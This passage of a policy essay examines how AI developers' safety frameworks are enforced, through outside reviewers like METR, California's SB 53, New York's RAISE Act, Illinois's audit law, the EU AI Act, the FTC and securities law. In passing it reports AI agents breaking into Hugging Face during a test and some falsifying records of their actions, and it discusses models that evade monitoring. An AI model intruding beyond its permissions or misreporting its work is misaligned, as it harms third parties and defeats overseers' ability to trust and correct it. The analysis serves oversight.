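METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. However, METR's *Featured Research* says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models) for its evaluations, research and engineering. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, but access is harder to replace than money. A reviewer who offends one donor can look for another, while only Anthropic can let it see Anthropic's unreleased models. METR admitted feeling this sort of pressure when it edited its report on the Hugging Face attack.

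The obvious remedy is to stop letting the company decide whether it is reviewed and by whom. Anthropic says in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the argument is good enough. Until then, it suggests, auditors and standards bodies could do this voluntarily. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read METR's full report, and backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let a few legislators read the redacted parts, but it is a clumsy way to run a check that may be needed every few months.

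Companies could fix much of this by contract in the meantime. The most useful term would have the reviewer publish its findings even if all the supporting evidence had to stay secret. The developer could keep the right to redact how its models are trained, but it would have no say over four findings: whether the reviewer thinks the threshold has been crossed, whether the promised safeguard was running and on what share of the work, whether the safeguard survived an attempt to defeat it, and the dates the delay began and ended. If the answer was "probably, but we can't be sure", the reviewer would publish that too, and in August 2026 it would have been more accurate than what Anthropic told the public.

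## Laws that attach consequences to a company's own framework

An outside reviewer can only report that a company broke its promise, but a state can penalise it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of these laws sets a capability threshold or lists the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. Each company still decides those itself, but it now breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework.

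Suppose the hypothetical company in the first section promises that staff will not use an agent over its cyber threshold until a monitor can block the agent's actions. If researchers start using the agent in February, before the monitor can do this, the state can seek a fine. If the framework promises only to "consider appropriate monitoring", the same researchers can do the same work without violating it. Such a law is only as strict as the company's wording, and it gives the company's lawyers a reason to make that wording vaguer.

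Legislators had some reason to accept this weakness. Developers have struggled to define thresholds that last more than a year, and a legislature would probably do worse. California's lawmakers also had the more modest aim of increasing openness. They found that the major developers already had frameworks but that not all of them reported enough.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Since January 2026, they have had to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.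 The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Under the law, a framework must describe how the company decides whether to use a model extensively internally, and how it manages the risk that the model will get around oversight during that use. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so state officials might learn that a company was running a dangerous agent under weak monitoring without the public finding out.

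Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and most of it requires death, injury or a catastrophe, none of which OpenAI's agents caused when they broke into Hugging Face. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, and some agents falsified records of what they had done. A prosecutor could argue that this qualifies, but OpenAI could reasonably answer that the falsification was small in scale, as METR found.

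A broader definition would have made little difference at OpenAI, which publicly disclosed its agents' link to the attack the day after finding it. It would have mattered more at Google, which confirmed its models' May breaches only after a newspaper reported them in September.

Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The law does not explain how to count violations, so a long breach might cost more than $1 million. Even so, a lawsuit's publicity and the internal documents it could reveal probably worry a company more than the fine. The law does not expressly let the attorney general stop a release or order a company to switch off an agent.

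SB 53 bars companies from punishing employees who manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting directly to the attorney general, if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This is stronger than the internal reporting channels described earlier because the attorney general can sue the company. An engineer outside this group who discovers by chance that a monitor is off would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

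### Changing the rule before breaking it

Under SB 53, a company may rewrite its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be good, and no official has to approve it.

Changing a framework later should not excuse an earlier breach, because the company had to follow the version in force at the time. But a company that sees a breach coming can loosen the rule first. OpenAI could have done this before launching GPT-5.3-Codex by adding a condition about autonomy to the safeguards column and explaining why. The Midas Project could then have objected that the rule was bad, but probably not that OpenAI had broken it.

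The 30-day period for publishing changes may also leave a gap. A company could change its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new text on 30 March. A court might hold that the old version applies until the new one is published, since the company has to publish the framework it follows, but the statute does not settle this.

### New York and Illinois

The legislature's 2025 version of New York's law would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a legal limit that did not depend on any company's framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and the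 amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's duty to follow a published framework and its 30-day rule for changes, but is stricter in some ways. A developer must describe its practices "in detail" and report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must approve any departure from quarterly summaries on internal use. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more information without a new law. Only the attorney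 general can sue a company for breaking its framework.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires yearly independent audits from 2028. California dropped a similar requirement from its bill. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of that bill's versions, shows that an earlier draft required yearly independent audits from 2030. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither of the other states has an equivalent.

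The auditor must have access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. It cannot have a financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviation, and assesses whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

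This audit goes well beyond Anthropic's yearly procedural review, because it covers whether the company followed the framework itself. If a framework requires a monitor that can block an agent's actions, the auditor should check whether one was running. But the auditor tests the company only against its own framework. An auditor of xAI could confirm that the company had judged its risks acceptable, but would have no published standard for deciding whether that judgement was right. A yearly audit also comes too late to stop a particular launch, although executives may be more careful if they know an auditor will read the records.

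### Europe's separate duty

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents, even if the company's own framework is weak. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must write a framework with risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. xAI's promise to "only proceed" on that condition closely resembles the code, so it may mostly restate a European commitment, even though it looked like the broadest voluntary promise of the three companies compared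 earlier.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce its risks or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, roughly Anthropic's annualized rate in the third quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

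| | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Does it reach internal use? | Can a company avoid a breach by rewriting its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, with confidential summaries to the state | Yes, for future conduct |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, with confidential summaries to the state | Yes, for future conduct |
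| Illinois, SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, with summaries and a yearly audit | Yes, for future conduct |
| EU, AI Act | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Mainly for models that the company also sells in the EU | Not the duty to reduce systemic risk |

The EU's rules are weakest on internal use, because the Act mostly applies to models that a company places on the European market. Signatories to the code agree to manage risk throughout such a model's life, including before release, but a research model that never leaves the company may fall outside the rules. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these. American states have a better rule for internal agents, though their penalties are weaker than the EU's.

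### Anthropic's enforceable document

California probably cannot enforce Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls the policy "our voluntary framework" and says in a footnote that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". The one for California is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic announced in December 2025.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
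|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic's voluntary policy on the most severe risks | Compliance with SB 53 |
| Meaning of catastrophe | The worst potential harms, such as existential threats | The statute's numbers for deaths, injuries and damage |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Included, according to Anthropic's announcement |
| How Anthropic changes it | With board approval, and publication by the date the change takes effect | With publication and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material |
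| Outside penalty for breaking it | None specific to the policy | Up to $1 million per violation |

Anthropic's compliance framework is broader than its voluntary policy in at least one respect. If Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, any written duty to do so more likely came from the framework than from the policy. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but California's rule on justifying changes probably did not apply because the pledge was in the voluntary policy.

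Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, takes the two documents as proof that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to. A more charitable explanation is that a company that wants to experiment with ambitious goals has good reason to keep them out of a text that exposes it to fines, and that Anthropic's policy covers dangers that no statute does. OpenAI also keeps two documents. Still, the arrangement lets a company earn public trust with promises other than the ones it accepts legal responsibility for.

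SB 53 gives a prosecutor two possible ways to act against Anthropic if it breaks its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The first is to argue that the policy is itself a framework under the law, since it seems to fit the broad definition of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic would reply that it published a different document to meet the requirement. The second is to use the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy, California could sue over the claim even if it could not enforce the policy itself.

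That second route is also limited, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report was more reassuring than the private one, but a lawsuit over the difference would be hard to win because the company's central estimate was below its threshold.

### Customers, investors and victims

General laws can apply to a promise in any document. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose claims mislead consumers about something that matters to them. It would have an obvious case against a developer that advertised a monitor and never switched it on. It would be nearly impossible to catch a developer breaking a promise to "strongly consider" a pause, because nobody can easily prove that the developer failed to do so. A first case usually ends in an order, and the company faces fines if it later violates that order.

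On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not prompt it. The FTC does not appear to have accused either company of breaking a safety promise.

Investors who buy shares in a public offering have a more direct remedy. They can sue the company if its registration statement contains a materially false or misleading statement, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This helps explain why Anthropic updated its prospectus so quickly as it approached its automated research threshold. Damages depend on investors' losses and could far exceed $1 million.

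But securities law encourages companies to disclose risks more than to reduce them. A company that tells investors it may lose control of its agents, and then does, has given them fair warning, though this does not protect the people whose systems the agents break into.

Those people can sue for negligence, and a framework might help them by showing what the company itself thought reasonable care required. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced five months before the governor signed SB 315, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. SB 315, by contrast, adds consequences for a developer that ignores its framework.

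### The first enforcement

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI could be an early test of SB 53 if it includes a claim under that law. A court may then have to decide which of OpenAI's two frameworks the law enforces and how to count violations. Even if each of the 80 incidents the attorney general cited were a separate violation, fines under SB 53 would total at most $80 million.

California and the EU do not appear to have publicly fined any company for breaking its safety framework. This is weak evidence about whether these laws work, because SB 53 was less than a year old when California sued, the Commission had held its powers for under four months, and the other two state laws had not taken effect.

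### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says it also recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody can sue a signatory merely for failing to appoint an auditor.

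It could still have some indirect legal effect. A company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor could face a deception claim. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and a prosecutor could argue that an audit endorsed by most of the leading companies has become one. But a company could comply by describing a very limited audit.

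### Proposals for Congress

Some proposals would have Congress set the rule itself. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release. A company that released a system without this testing would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

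Amodei's proposal is an outline for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits include a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build better ones. A waiting period leaves little to interpret, unlike a capability threshold, and an inspector could check it by comparing two dates. The waiting period would also apply to competitors, which would remove much of the commercial argument against it.

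A fixed waiting period, however, can end before the safeguards are ready. The hypothetical company finished its agent in January and needed until September to build a monitor. A 90-day wait would delay the researchers until April, and they could then use the agent for five months without adequate oversight. A stronger rule would require both the wait and a working monitor.

Mowshowitz supports audited risk assessments but doubts that Congress could write a requirement hard for a reluctant company to game. He asks who would audit the reports and who would decide whether they were good enough. Regulators in aviation and medicine answer similar questions, but they had decades to develop their standards.

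Companies and politicians also disagree about whether a federal law should override the state ones. Supporters of a federal override want to spare developers a different set of rules in every state, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork". The three states' frontier safety laws are fairly uniform, though, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that they share a core template. They differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and the Illinois audit, and a company could satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point.

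In 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a later White House executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of losing funding might discourage other states from passing AI laws.

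Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants to keep existing liability for harm, even for companies that comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and would let Congress override state rules on frontier models only on the specific matters a federal law already covers. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a duty to publish a framework but not to follow it, a company could again break its own safety rules without breaking a law written to enforce them.
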